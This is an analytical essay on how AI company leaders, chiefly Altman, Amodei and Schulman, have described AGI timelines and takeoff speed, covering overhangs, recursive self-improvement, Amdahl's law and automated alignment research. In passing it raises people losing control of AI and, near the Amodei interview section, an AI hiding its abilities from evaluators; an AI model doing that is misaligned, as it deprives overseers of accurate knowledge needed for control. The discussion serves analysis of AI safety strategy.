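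Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and several rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months. The safety researchers he spoke to said they were already fully occupied with existing systems. The plan also required companies to give up profitable launches later, when those launches would be worth most. Still, he welcomed the post's commitments and asked OpenAI to say more exactly what would trigger them. The post had cited a cap on shareholders' returns and control by a nonprofit as guards against reckless behaviour, but in October 2025 OpenAI added a notice that this account of its structure was out of date, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*.

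Hadshar and Lintz conceded more to the critics than Altman had. They wrote that a slow takeoff after a long wait would in theory be safer than one that started soon, because people would have just as long to adapt during it and more time beforehand. Short timelines are attractive only if they make a slow takeoff more likely. If, again with invented numbers, acceleration brought AGI five years sooner and lengthened the takeoff from one year to two, superintelligence would arrive four years earlier overall. Acceleration would then be worthwhile only if one extra year during the takeoff did more good than five years before it. Hadshar and Lintz thought time during a takeoff was more valuable than time before it, but neither was fully convinced by the whole case.

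One reader replied that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. Another accepted this and treated acceleration as a bet. He guessed that if AI takes off suddenly and is hard to control, acceleration would cut humanity's chance of survival from 1% to nothing. If chip supply determines the pace and control is only tricky, acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If both scenarios are equally likely, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% with restraint. Almost all of that difference comes from the 50% estimate, for which he offered no evidence. Anyone who thinks, as Alexander did, that acceleration also contributes to a race would make that estimate much lower.

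### Altman's plan to build more chips

In February 2024 Fortune (2024) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion for a project to make AI chips. The Journal's unnamed sources said he was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. The sum was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023, and few people expected him to raise it. But according to the essay *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024), 1% of it would nearly double what the industry had spent on chip-making equipment the year before. The essay called the plan a contradiction, because a year earlier Altman had wanted AGI soon on the grounds that waiting would let computing power accumulate, and he was now proposing to make it accumulate faster. It ended by inviting him to explain if he had changed his mind about overhangs.

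Some readers defended him, arguing that an overhang consists of idle chips, whereas developers would use new chips as soon as they were made and learn from each improvement. One reader who worked on AI hardware added that chips designed for today's models might be unable to run a very different kind of AI, so they would be of little use if someone suddenly discovered one.

A critic answered with two thought experiments. If a century of technological progress happened overnight, extremely powerful AI would exist the next day, so speeding up progress cannot always make takeoff slower. If humanity hibernated for twenty years and then resumed where it had left off, AGI would come later but takeoff would be just as fast. The speed of takeoff depends on which input is scarce. If it is chips, as Altman's 2023 argument implied, then making them plentiful as soon as possible is the wrong way to get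 a slow takeoff. The defender who had argued most for building everything faster then admitted that he might have got carried away.

I find the critic's answer convincing as far as Altman's own argument goes.

Chips that are used immediately do not form an idle stock, but they bring forward the date at which 64 units exist, as in the example of a rush to build. The essay's author later commented that OpenAI had secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025, about a fifth of the sum reported for the chip plan. By then Altman had written in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had already begun.

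### Superintelligence within the decade

OpenAI published two more texts in 2023 that gave time frames for AI well beyond human level. In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called it "conceivable" that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. They also suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year.

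A yearly limit would slow a takeoff directly, however many chips there were. But unless chip production slowed too, unused computing power would accumulate, creating an overhang that could let anyone who broke the limit leap ahead. Inspectors would therefore have to enforce the limit for as long as the danger lasted. The three founders proposed tracking computing power and energy use, which would help.

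They thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, because building it got cheaper each year and the number of developers was rising rapidly. Those trends support Altman's claim that coordination is easier early. But the same trends weaken the case for a slow takeoff, since several years between AGI and superintelligence would give many more developers time to catch up and refuse to cooperate.

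On 5 July, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far. The following May, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had never received anything close to that.

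Neither date determines how fast the takeoff would be. If superintelligence came by the end of 2029, the takeoff would last at most six and a half years, and that long only if AGI had arrived on the day of the announcement. It would last at most two and a half years if AGI came in mid-2027, and six months if AGI came in mid-2029. Most company leaders would call the first two slow and the last one fast. Sutskever and Leike did not commit to any of these. They explained in a footnote that they were very uncertain about the speed of development and had therefore chosen the harder target of aligning superintelligence instead of AGI.

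Their method is more relevant to takeoff speed than their dates are. They wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then use "vast amounts of compute" to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. Leike said in an interview that year that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter system, but that aligning the next generation of model was a substantially easier problem. This approach depends on a slow takeoff in that each generation must be only somewhat better than the last, with enough time between generations to check the work.

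The plan to automate alignment research also depends on capabilities that could cause a fast takeoff. An AI that can do alignment research at human level can probably do other AI research too, and a company with enough chips to run thousands of copies on safety could run them on capability instead. The plan would even benefit from an overhang, because spare computing power would let the company run more automated researchers. Whether they made the takeoff safer or merely faster would depend largely on how the company divided its chips between safety and capability research.

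### What Schulman would do if AGI came early

In the May 2024 podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed John Schulman, who led the team that turned OpenAI's raw models into usable assistants. Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived the next year. Schulman did not expect AGI that soon, but he said it could be two or three years away and agreed that it was reasonable to plan for it.

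Schulman said that if AGI came much sooner than expected, OpenAI might slow down training and deployment until it was fairly sure it could handle the system safely. That might mean not training an even smarter version, testing it in isolation, or releasing it only on a small scale. Patel pointed out that other companies would soon have similar systems. Schulman replied that the large developers would need to agree on limits, or competition would lead them to compromise on safety. He thought they could agree because so few organisations could afford to train the largest models, but he was not sure how long an agreement could last.

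Patel then asked what the companies would be waiting for during a pause. "I don't have a good answer to that," Schulman said. When pressed, he said he hoped the companies would solve the alignment problem well enough to deploy, but he did not offer a way to test whether they had.

Schulman hoped to avoid a pause. If everyone locked their systems down, he said, there would be a "big buildup in potential energy". He preferred that companies keep releasing models that were each a little better than the last, improve safety at the same pace, and slow down if things began to look scary. This is the same argument as the 2023 case for iterative deployment, except that the buildup is of unreleased ability rather than unused chips. He was less sure that progress would be smooth enough for gradual releases. He thought training models on longer tasks might bring sudden jumps, after which a company would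 need to test much more and monitor the system constantly once it was in use.

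## Anthropic and the compressed 21st century, 2023 to January 2026

On 8 March 2023, twelve days after Altman's post on planning for AGI, Anthropic published its own account of where AI was heading. Its leaders also expected AI to help build better AI, but over the next three years they wrote more about how quickly the world outside the laboratories could change once very capable AI existed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former OpenAI researcher, gave his main answer in October 2024, predicting that biology would advance about ten times as fast as usual. Until January 2026, he barely discussed how fast AI itself would improve.

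### Anthropic's position in 2023

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said AI would start to have very large effects "perhaps in the coming decade". The company expected rapid progress because models had improved predictably as developers trained them with more computing power. It added that using AI in AI research could make the move beyond human abilities "especially swift". It already saw small signs of this. Code-writing models were making its researchers more productive, and Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model checks answers against written principles, had reduced its need for human feedback.

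OpenAI wanted AGI soon, followed by a slow takeoff. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but that it had to prepare for one lasting years or decades. It had also been slower to release its work. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and at first used it for safety research rather than releasing it, and it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. One objection to this approach is OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, that society learns nothing from a model that stays in the laboratory. Anthropic admitted that its whole picture "may be completely wrongheaded" and that working on AI might have biased it.

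That August, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked Amodei whether an intelligence explosion made sense to him. Amodei described AI first making researchers more productive, then matching them, and finally doing most of the research. He thought the basic logic was likely right but suspected that every detailed model of it was right about one thing and wrong about ten.

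Amodei thought an AI might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years. He did not think such an AI could take over AI research. A laboratory needs something that can substantially speed up the thousand best experts, and an AI that is better than the average person at every task may not do that. He said the timing of the later stages was murky, though he suspected they would all come within a few years.

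Amodei expected AI to pass through human level gradually. One reason, he told Patel, was that the range of human ability had turned out to be wide, and models reached it at different times for different tasks. Older diagrams of intelligence place the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, which implies that an improving AI would go from one to the other almost at once. But models could write a page without using the letter E, perhaps better than any person, while still making silly mistakes in fairly simple proofs. Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly had often been developing for some time. Before a model first got a sum right, the probability it gave to the correct answer might have risen from one in a million to one in a thousand.

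Patel also asked whether progress would speed up or slow down overall, given that larger models bring diminishing returns while AI helps with research. Amodei said this was very unclear. He attributed most of the acceleration at that time to money, and expected spending on the largest models to grow about a hundredfold. He distrusted any precise mathematical prediction, but said "it's going to happen fast".

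### A country of geniuses

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Amodei wrote about "powerful AI" because he disliked the term AGI. He defined it as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do at a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and work on its own for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could then run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer, but he focused on what would happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

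This is a question about takeoff, but it starts unusually late, with powerful AI, which is well beyond what most people mean by AGI. Amodei also measured speed in an unusual way, by progress in medicine and living standards instead of by AI ability.

Borrowing from economics, Amodei argued that more intelligence adds little to a project that is short of something else, just as hiring more pilots adds little to an air force that has run out of planes. He rejected both the idea that the geniuses would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that they would add very little. He credited the second concern to the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias, though he doubted that either fully believed it.

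Amodei listed five possible constraints. The first was the speed of the outside world, since cells grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and smarter physicists would still need a bigger accelerator. Some systems are chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every day, for example, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about ten days. People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Finally, physical laws limit things such as how many transistors fit on a chip.

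Amodei thought AI could gradually get around all of these constraints except physical law. It might invent laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help improve the system of clinical trials. He therefore expected progress to be heavily constrained at first and less so later.

### Why ten times and not a hundred

Suppose a ten-year medical project spends nine years on thinking, planning and analysis, which AI can shorten, and one year waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, which it can't.

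| Speed-up of the thinking | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 1x |
| 10x | 1.9 years | 5.3x |
| 100x | 1.09 years | 9.2x |
| 1,000x | 1.01 years | 9.9x |
| Unlimited | 1 year | 10x |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the time cannot be shortened, the whole project can go at most 1/f times as fast. If f is one tenth, even infinite intelligence makes the project at most 10 times as fast. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person gets most of that speedup, and an infinitely fast one would save only about another month.

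The maximum speedup depends entirely on f, the fraction of the time that cannot be shortened. If f is a fifth, the maximum is 5x, and if it is a hundredth, the maximum is 100x. Amodei did not estimate f. He based his tenfold figure on how biologists had made their most important discoveries.

He estimated that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as genome sequencing, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. He thought the rate could be at least ten times higher with many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise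 they could use it to edit genes. Since most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, researchers could pursue many at once.

Amodei concluded from this that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". That is a tenfold speedup if 50 years of progress take 5 and 100 take 10, but the ranges allow anything from 5x to 20x. CRISPR's history is good evidence that biology has been short of ideas, but weaker evidence about what would happen if ideas became plentiful, because laboratories would then be short of time and equipment to test them.

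Amodei also asked himself, "Why not 100x?" He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. Both are speed-ups of at least 100x, so he cannot have meant 10x as a ceiling on all progress. The difference is that some experiments have to follow one another. In the invented example, copies of the AI could finish a hundred projects in a year by running them side by side, but they could not finish any of them in a month. A cure that needed three rounds of experiments, each building on the last, would take at least three years.

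Amodei thought medicine might eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years, though he noted that people might not know within the decade that lifespan had doubled. He expected some readers to find this "pretty tame", but he thought tame was good because society probably could not absorb much faster change without extreme turbulence.

### What the geniuses would do to AI

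The geniuses could also work on better AI, but Amodei discussed this only in a footnote. He thought it would probably happen, but that its effect would be "smaller than you might imagine". He expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thought time, data and the other limits would eventually determine how much that helped science outside AI.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* found this far too slow. The commenter wrote that Amodei seemed to assume the world would spend five to ten years with a million AIs slightly smarter than the smartest people, and that he gave no reason for AI to stop there. The commenter added that if Amodei expected people to hold AI back deliberately, he should have said so. Another reader replied by quoting the footnote.

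The footnote is only a partial answer to the objection. Its argument holds for the ten-year project as described, where waiting takes up nearly all the remaining time once AI thinks 100 times as fast as a person. But a smarter AI might also reduce the waiting, by designing one experiment that does the work of five or by replacing an animal study with a simulation. Amodei mentioned both kinds of improvement. If they cut the waiting from a year to ten weeks, the limit would rise from 10x to 50x.

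AI research also involves less waiting than medicine, because its experiments run on computers and do not need patients. Researchers still have to wait for chips and training runs, but if these took up only a fiftieth of the time, Amdahl's law would again allow a speedup of up to 50x. Amodei's method needs an estimate of that fraction to produce a forecast for AI research, and in 2024 he did not give one. The omission matters more for safety than for his medical predictions. If AI improves fifty times faster, the length of a cancer trial does not give extra time to the people who have to keep AI under control.

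In December 2025, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in The Guardian's *Ultimate risk AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control* (2025) that humanity would have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He said this could set off a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when people lose control. He called the choice "the biggest decision" and urged governments and society to take part in it.

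Kaplan's date for the decision does not indicate how fast AI would improve afterwards. He also treated full RSI as something people could still accept or refuse, much as Altman had in 2015 when he wanted a human to approve each iteration of self-improving software. But AI's share of the research may grow a little with every model, so a company may never face one big decision. Anthropic had already reported a small contribution from AI in 2023.

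### The loop in "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei published his second long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, on 26 January 2026. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) put its length at about 20,000 words, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. This time, Amodei discussed AI's work on AI in the opening pages.

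He said that three years earlier, AI had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code, but now some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing it almost all their coding. If progress continued at this rate, he said, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years.

He then wrote that this "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress". He said AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so was already speeding up work on the next generation. This feedback loop might be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI "autonomously builds the next", or between early 2027 and early 2028. In 2024 he had told readers to expect a smaller effect than they might imagine. That statement concerned science outside AI, so the two are compatible, but he now gave the feedback loop much more weight.

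Amodei also asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027 and could take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries took. People who cite 2027 as his prediction are quoting this thought experiment. He forecast that powerful AI had "a decent chance" of arriving within one or two years and "a very strong chance" of arriving within the next few. He acknowledged that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined.

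In the essay, Amodei gave a rough date for AI that builds its own successor, which fills part of the gap left in 2024. He also predicted that the loop would "accelerate rapidly in the coming months and years". But he did not estimate how long each generation would take once people were no longer needed, which would determine whether an autonomous loop sped up or slowed down.

His evidence for acceleration was also weak. He relied on how much code AI wrote and on what he had seen inside Anthropic, where he could "feel the pace of progress". Outsiders could not check what he had seen. The amount of code AI wrote proves less than it seems to, as he partly acknowledged in a footnote, where he distinguished writing all the code from doing a software engineer's whole job. Under Amdahl's law, if coding takes half the time needed to build a model, a laboratory that could code instantly would build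 models only twice as fast.

In another interview with Patel in 2026, Amodei said that the technology had advanced about as he had expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is as long as the wait he had forecast for AI that builds its successor. He also said that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone would know. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees but raises two exceptions. The AI might be capable and hostile enough to hide its abilities, or a laboratory might keep it secret.

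### Trials, regulators and slow customers

Other critics think Amodei expects change too quickly. Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for their field, arguing that it can analyse data but cannot produce better data. Amodei answered that he meant a virtual biologist that would design experiments, have robots or people carry them out, and invent new ways to measure things, rather than a tool for analysis.

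Clinical trials are a harder problem because they often take years. Amodei blamed much of the delay on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers need huge trials to show that it works. When a treatment works very well, regulators can approve it sooner. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thought that roughly two months would arguably have been enough. If a drug took about a year from start to finish and researchers needed only a few attempts, medicine could still change radically in 5 to 10 years.

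Amodei is right about the size of trials. As a rule, a treatment with ten times the effect needs only about a hundredth as many patients. But smaller trials aren't always shorter. COVID was spreading so widely that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers within months, whereas researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might have to wait years for untreated participants to fall ill. Amodei hoped for better laboratory models, and for measurable signs of ageing that would show early whether a treatment worked. Researchers would first have to show that those signs predict health decades later, which could also take a long time.

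Amodei counted regulation among the limits but expected it to change. He wrote that AI could help improve the trial system or create new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. In a later policy essay, he listed scientific innovation as one of five policy areas that needed rethinking.

The last objection is that businesses will adopt AI slowly. Amodei agreed that some would take years, so he allowed up to five years for his forecast of office job losses, though he expected powerful AI much sooner. But he thought slow adoption would "merely buy us time". He argued that companies were adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that start-ups would either help the slow ones or replace them. That seems more likely in software than in medicine or construction, where start-ups need the same permits as existing companies.

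He still expected much faster economic growth, and wrote that in 2024 he had suggested 10–20% a year might be possible. The 2024 essay actually gave 20% as a "dream scenario" for developing countries. Growth of 20% a year would just meet the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, while 10% would fall well short.

Amodei thought AI might build its own successor within two years, but in January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every democracy stopped, authoritarian countries would continue. A reader of *On The Adolescence of Technology* wondered whether he just hadn't yet found evidence that would persuade China to stop. Amodei thought that at most "a slight moderation" was possible. He said democracies could deny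 their rivals advanced chips, gain a lead of a few years, and use some of that time to build powerful AI more carefully.

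## Altman from late 2024 to 2026, when he said the takeoff had begun and would feel gentle

Like Amodei, Altman made stronger claims about speed as AI improved. In September 2024 he thought superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. In June 2025 he wrote that the takeoff had started, and in July 2026 he said the world was in the singularity, a time when technology improves too fast for people to predict it or keep up. He usually added that the change would be gradual and that ordinary life would mostly go on. In 2023 he had argued that a slow takeoff would be safer, but he now argued that even very rapid progress would feel manageable to the people living through it, a different claim that needs different evidence.

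### From a few thousand days to a fast takeoff

In *The Intelligence Age*, a post on his personal site, Altman wrote that within a couple of decades people would do things that would have seemed like magic to their grandparents. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, highlighted his statement that superintelligence might exist "in a few thousand days (!)". Two to three thousand days from the post would be between March 2030 and December 2032. Marketing AI Institute quoted a more measured line from the post, "It won't happen all at once". Like OpenAI's 2023 dates, Altman's estimate did not specify how long the takeoff would last.

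Altman followed this with *Reflections*, which VentureBeat (2025) dated to 5 January 2025. He was now confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and the company was beginning to aim beyond it, at superintelligence. He did not estimate how far apart AGI and superintelligence were. He still thought gradual release was the best way to make AI safe. He also recalled that OpenAI's staff had always expected a tipping point that would start the AI revolution, and were surprised that it was the launch of ChatGPT. Developers were already chatting with OpenAI's models before then, so the number of users jumped in November 2022 much more than the ability of the software did, which shows that the public can experience a sudden change without one in the laboratory.

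In a podcast released the next day, Altman told the psychologist Adam Grant that he thought the whole economy would eventually transform, according to Fortune (2025). That prediction didn't specify how fast.

He addressed takeoff directly on Friday 31 January, when he and colleagues answered questions from Reddit users. Slashdot's *Sam Altman* relayed a report that gives the date. Asked about recursive self-improvement, he wrote that a fast takeoff was "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago". A couple of years earlier, he had published OpenAI's case for a slow takeoff and, as *What can we learn from Lex Fridman’s interview with Sam Altman?* records, described the same four combinations of timeline and takeoff to the podcaster Lex Fridman.

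In *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, McKay called this a notable shift from a more measured position. The size of the shift is unknown because Altman gave no probability; he might have gone from 5% to 10% or from 30% to 60%. He also did not say how many months he would call fast. According to the fuller quotation on a blog run by the headset maker VIVE, he added that it was "probably time to write something about this".

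### Steady intelligence and exploding value

Nine days later Altman published *Three Observations*, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 February. Altman proposed three rules that together imply something about the shape of takeoff, though he did not mention it.

The first rule is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. Every tenfold increase in resources therefore raises intelligence by the same amount, or one step. Intelligence rises by one step a year if resources grow tenfold every year and by two steps if they grow a hundredfold, but the pace is steady in both cases. It accelerates under this rule only if the growth rate of resources keeps increasing.

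Altman's second rule is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. His own example was of a faster fall: the price of a token, the small chunk of text by which companies charge, which he wrote fell about 150-fold between early 2023 and mid-2024. Over eighteen months, that is roughly 28-fold a year.

Altman's third rule is that each steady gain in intelligence brings a "super-exponential" gain in social and economic value. For example, if the first step multiplies the value by ten, the next might multiply it by a hundred. He gave no data or derivation for this. Together, the rules describe a takeoff in the economy instead of the laboratory, with capability rising linearly while its economic effects grow explosively.

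Yet he also wrote that the world "will not change all at once; it never does", and that people would spend 2025 much as they had spent 2024. He thought that by 2035 anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone alive in 2025 combined. This forecast roughly extends his second rule over a decade. A cost that falls tenfold a year for ten years falls by a factor of ten billion, slightly more than the number of people on Earth. The forecast fails if the price stops falling at that rate.

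### The loops in "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman published *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can get back out. An astronaut crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would notice nothing special, which fits Altman's remark that the world was much less weird than it seemed it should be. But the comparison also suggests that the takeoff can't be reversed, and it gives no reason to expect that what follows will be gentle.

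Altman placed the start of the takeoff before AGI, since he described the systems of 2025 only as close to it. His evidence was that these systems were smarter than people in many ways, that software agents had begun to do real intellectual work, and that scientists reported that AI made them two or three times as productive. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, in that case, their wages had not doubled or tripled too. Wages can lag behind productivity for years, so this is only weak evidence against the reported gains. METR's later survey gives a better reason for caution, because its respondents estimated that AI increased the value of their work much less than their speed.

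Altman then described three loops, each of which could make progress feed on itself.

In the first, AI speeds up research on AI. He thought it might lead to better algorithms or new kinds of computing hardware. He conceded that using AI tools this way differs from an AI rewriting its own code without help, but called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". It belongs to the lowest grade of self-improvement. The word "larval" also implies that a stronger form will follow, because larvae normally grow into adults. His colleague Dean Ball later called much the same thing "weak recursion", which leaves open whether a stronger form will follow.

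In the second loop, revenue from AI products attracts investment in data centres, which run stronger AI that earns more revenue. In the third, people would have to make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way", but those robots could then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres.

These loops would run at different speeds. An AI that finds a better algorithm can use it within days or weeks, but a data centre takes longer to build. A robot population that doubled every year would grow from one million to about a billion in ten years, while one that doubled every three months would take only two and a half years. Altman did not suggest a doubling time. His third loop matters most to the argument with Amodei, who expected the physical world to slow even a data centre full of geniuses. Robots could reduce that delay by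 building laboratories and equipment, though they could not make cells grow faster.

Altman also wrote that as robots take over the construction of data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards a limit, the cost of electricity. Once it reaches that limit, intelligence can get cheaper only if electricity does or if computers use less of it. He put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity for about 29,000 queries.

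### A smooth curve can still be a fast one

Altman expected the takeoff to feel gentle because, he wrote, an exponential curve "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is smooth throughout. Ten years earlier he had warned that progress might "all of a sudden go vertical", but in the new essay he treated the vertical stretch as an effect of perspective.

The mathematics is right. If something doubles every year, next year's gain always equals everything gained so far, so the curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. But this is true of every exponential, whether it doubles every week or every century, so one can't infer the speed of growth from the curve's shape.

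It also requires the growth rate to stay the same, and the loops Altman described would raise it. He wrote that if AI allowed people to do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different". Those rates would be 10 and 120 times the old pace. He asked readers to compare how incredible something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with how the five years had actually felt. The comparison is reassuring only if the next such change also takes about five years.

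| Pace of progress | Time to repeat the change of 2020–2025 | Progress during a four-year term of government |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 5 years | 4 years' worth |
| 10x | 6 months | 40 years' worth |
| 120x | About 15 days | 480 years' worth |

The pace could rise smoothly from the first row to the last. But at 10x, a law on AI that took a parliament two years to pass would cover technology that was twenty years out of date by the earlier pace of progress.

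The table's figures are based on reading "a decade's worth of research" as a decade's worth of results. Altman could argue in his defence that he meant ten times as much work by researchers. Capability would then improve perhaps only twice as fast, on Cotra's rough estimate, and repeating the change of 2020–2025 would take two and a half years. Daily life might change even more slowly. But he used the phrase to explain why progress would be so different, which suggests that he meant results.

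### Mowshowitz and Pethokoukis on the essay

In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for publishing the essay and then went through it passage by passage, disputing most of it. He argued that building superintelligence would make the world strange, but being close to building it does not. If the takeoff had started, he thought, the quiet of 2025 was either "the calm before the storm" or the way exponentials behave. He doubted that people had got used to AI. He had not found time to learn what the newest models could do, and thought most people coped by ignoring them.

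Altman had written that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replied that people did all of that in 1000 BC, so Altman was promising little more than that they would be alive. He agreed that people can adapt to a great deal, but said they cannot adapt to being killed, or to competing for a living against something far more capable. Altman also expected new jobs to replace old ones, as they did after the industrial revolution. Mowshowitz answered that earlier machines were tools that still needed people, whereas superintelligent AI would do the new jobs too.

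He had a similar answer to Altman's suggestion that people and machines would slowly merge. In chess, computers overtook people, and for a short while a person working with a computer beat either one alone. After that the person added nothing. If other work follows the same path, people and AI will work together only briefly before AI works alone. People may stay useful longer in other fields, since chess is a closed game with fixed rules, but Altman did not explain why the partnership should last.

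Mowshowitz was harshest about Altman's plan at the end of the essay to solve the alignment problem first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Altman did not explain how to solve alignment. Mowshowitz thought that wide availability conflicted with Altman's version of alignment, because an AI that acts on what humanity collectively wants cannot also give each user great freedom. He read Altman's closing hope that the world would scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" as a request not to regulate him.

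Most of these objections are about whether people would keep control, and they would apply as much to a takeoff lasting thirty years as to one lasting three. They still count against Altman's description of the takeoff as "gentle", because a slow loss of control would not be gentle in any sense that matters. Mowshowitz said less about speed itself. He expected the singularity to happen too fast for anyone to manage, but he gave no more of a model for this than Altman had given for the opposite view.

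James Pethokoukis was friendlier in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*. He writes in favour of faster technological progress, and he was inclined to believe in a gentle transition because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory to raising measured productivity. But he also read the essay as an attempt to calm people down. Amodei had recently warned of 20% unemployment, and a Pew survey had found that only 17% of Americans viewed AI positively, against 56% of experts.

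Pethokoukis also doubted Altman's timeline. He saw no sign of a rapid transformation in economic data, business adoption or market prices, and thought the only evidence for it was heavy investment and what chief executives said. His doubt and his sympathy both rest on how slowly technologies spread. If AI spreads as slowly as earlier ones did, ordinary life will change gently, but the wonders Altman expected by 2035 will probably be late.

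### From the Turing test to the singularity

*AI progress and recommendations*, which OpenAI published on 6 November 2025, supported the argument for calm with a historical example. For decades people had treated the Turing test, in which a machine converses well enough to pass for a person, as a great milestone, but daily life carried on after AI passed the popular version of it. The example is fair, but unlike conversation alone, AI research speeds up the next advance. OpenAI thought existing systems seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%, as quoted in the trade publication Capacity. OpenAI also called the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them. That condition is firmer than any in Altman's June essay.

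The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* also reported the post's claim that the price of a unit of intelligence was falling fortyfold a year. In February Altman had said tenfold, but his own example then implied about 28-fold, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that prices had begun to fall faster.

On 19 February 2026 Altman told a summit in Delhi that the world might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", according to ANI's *India's leadership in Sovereign AI great to watch* (2026). He added that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them, but he did not say how to measure this. He also called spreading AI widely the only fair and safe way forward, according to Rediff's *OpenAI CEO hails India's 'incredible' AI growth* (2026).

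If Altman's takeoff began by June 2025 and reaches early superintelligence around February 2028, as he estimated in Delhi, it would last a little under three years. His 2024 estimate of a "few thousand days" implied about five to seven and a half years. Most company leaders would call both slow, but the Delhi estimate leaves much less time to adapt.

Altman went further in a podcast episode of Relentless released on 25 July 2026, saying "We're now, like, in the singularity." He said he had waited for this his whole life and expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the threshold at which technology can improve itself, but the remarks it quoted from Altman do not mention self-improvement.

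Altman seems to have meant something less definite than the arrival the headline suggests. According to Zhidongxi's *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese write-up of the interview, he described a long exponential with no single point at which it ignites. Without such a point, nobody can check whether the world has passed it. He also thought that humanity was in a decisive period from which the curve could go in very different directions. To illustrate the speed, he described a start-up about two weeks old that had rebuilt a whole set of office software, which he thought would until recently have taken a year. That would be about 26 times as fast, but it is one anecdote about writing software. When asked what held OpenAI back, he named transistors first and then electricity, so the physical parts of his loops were still the slow ones.

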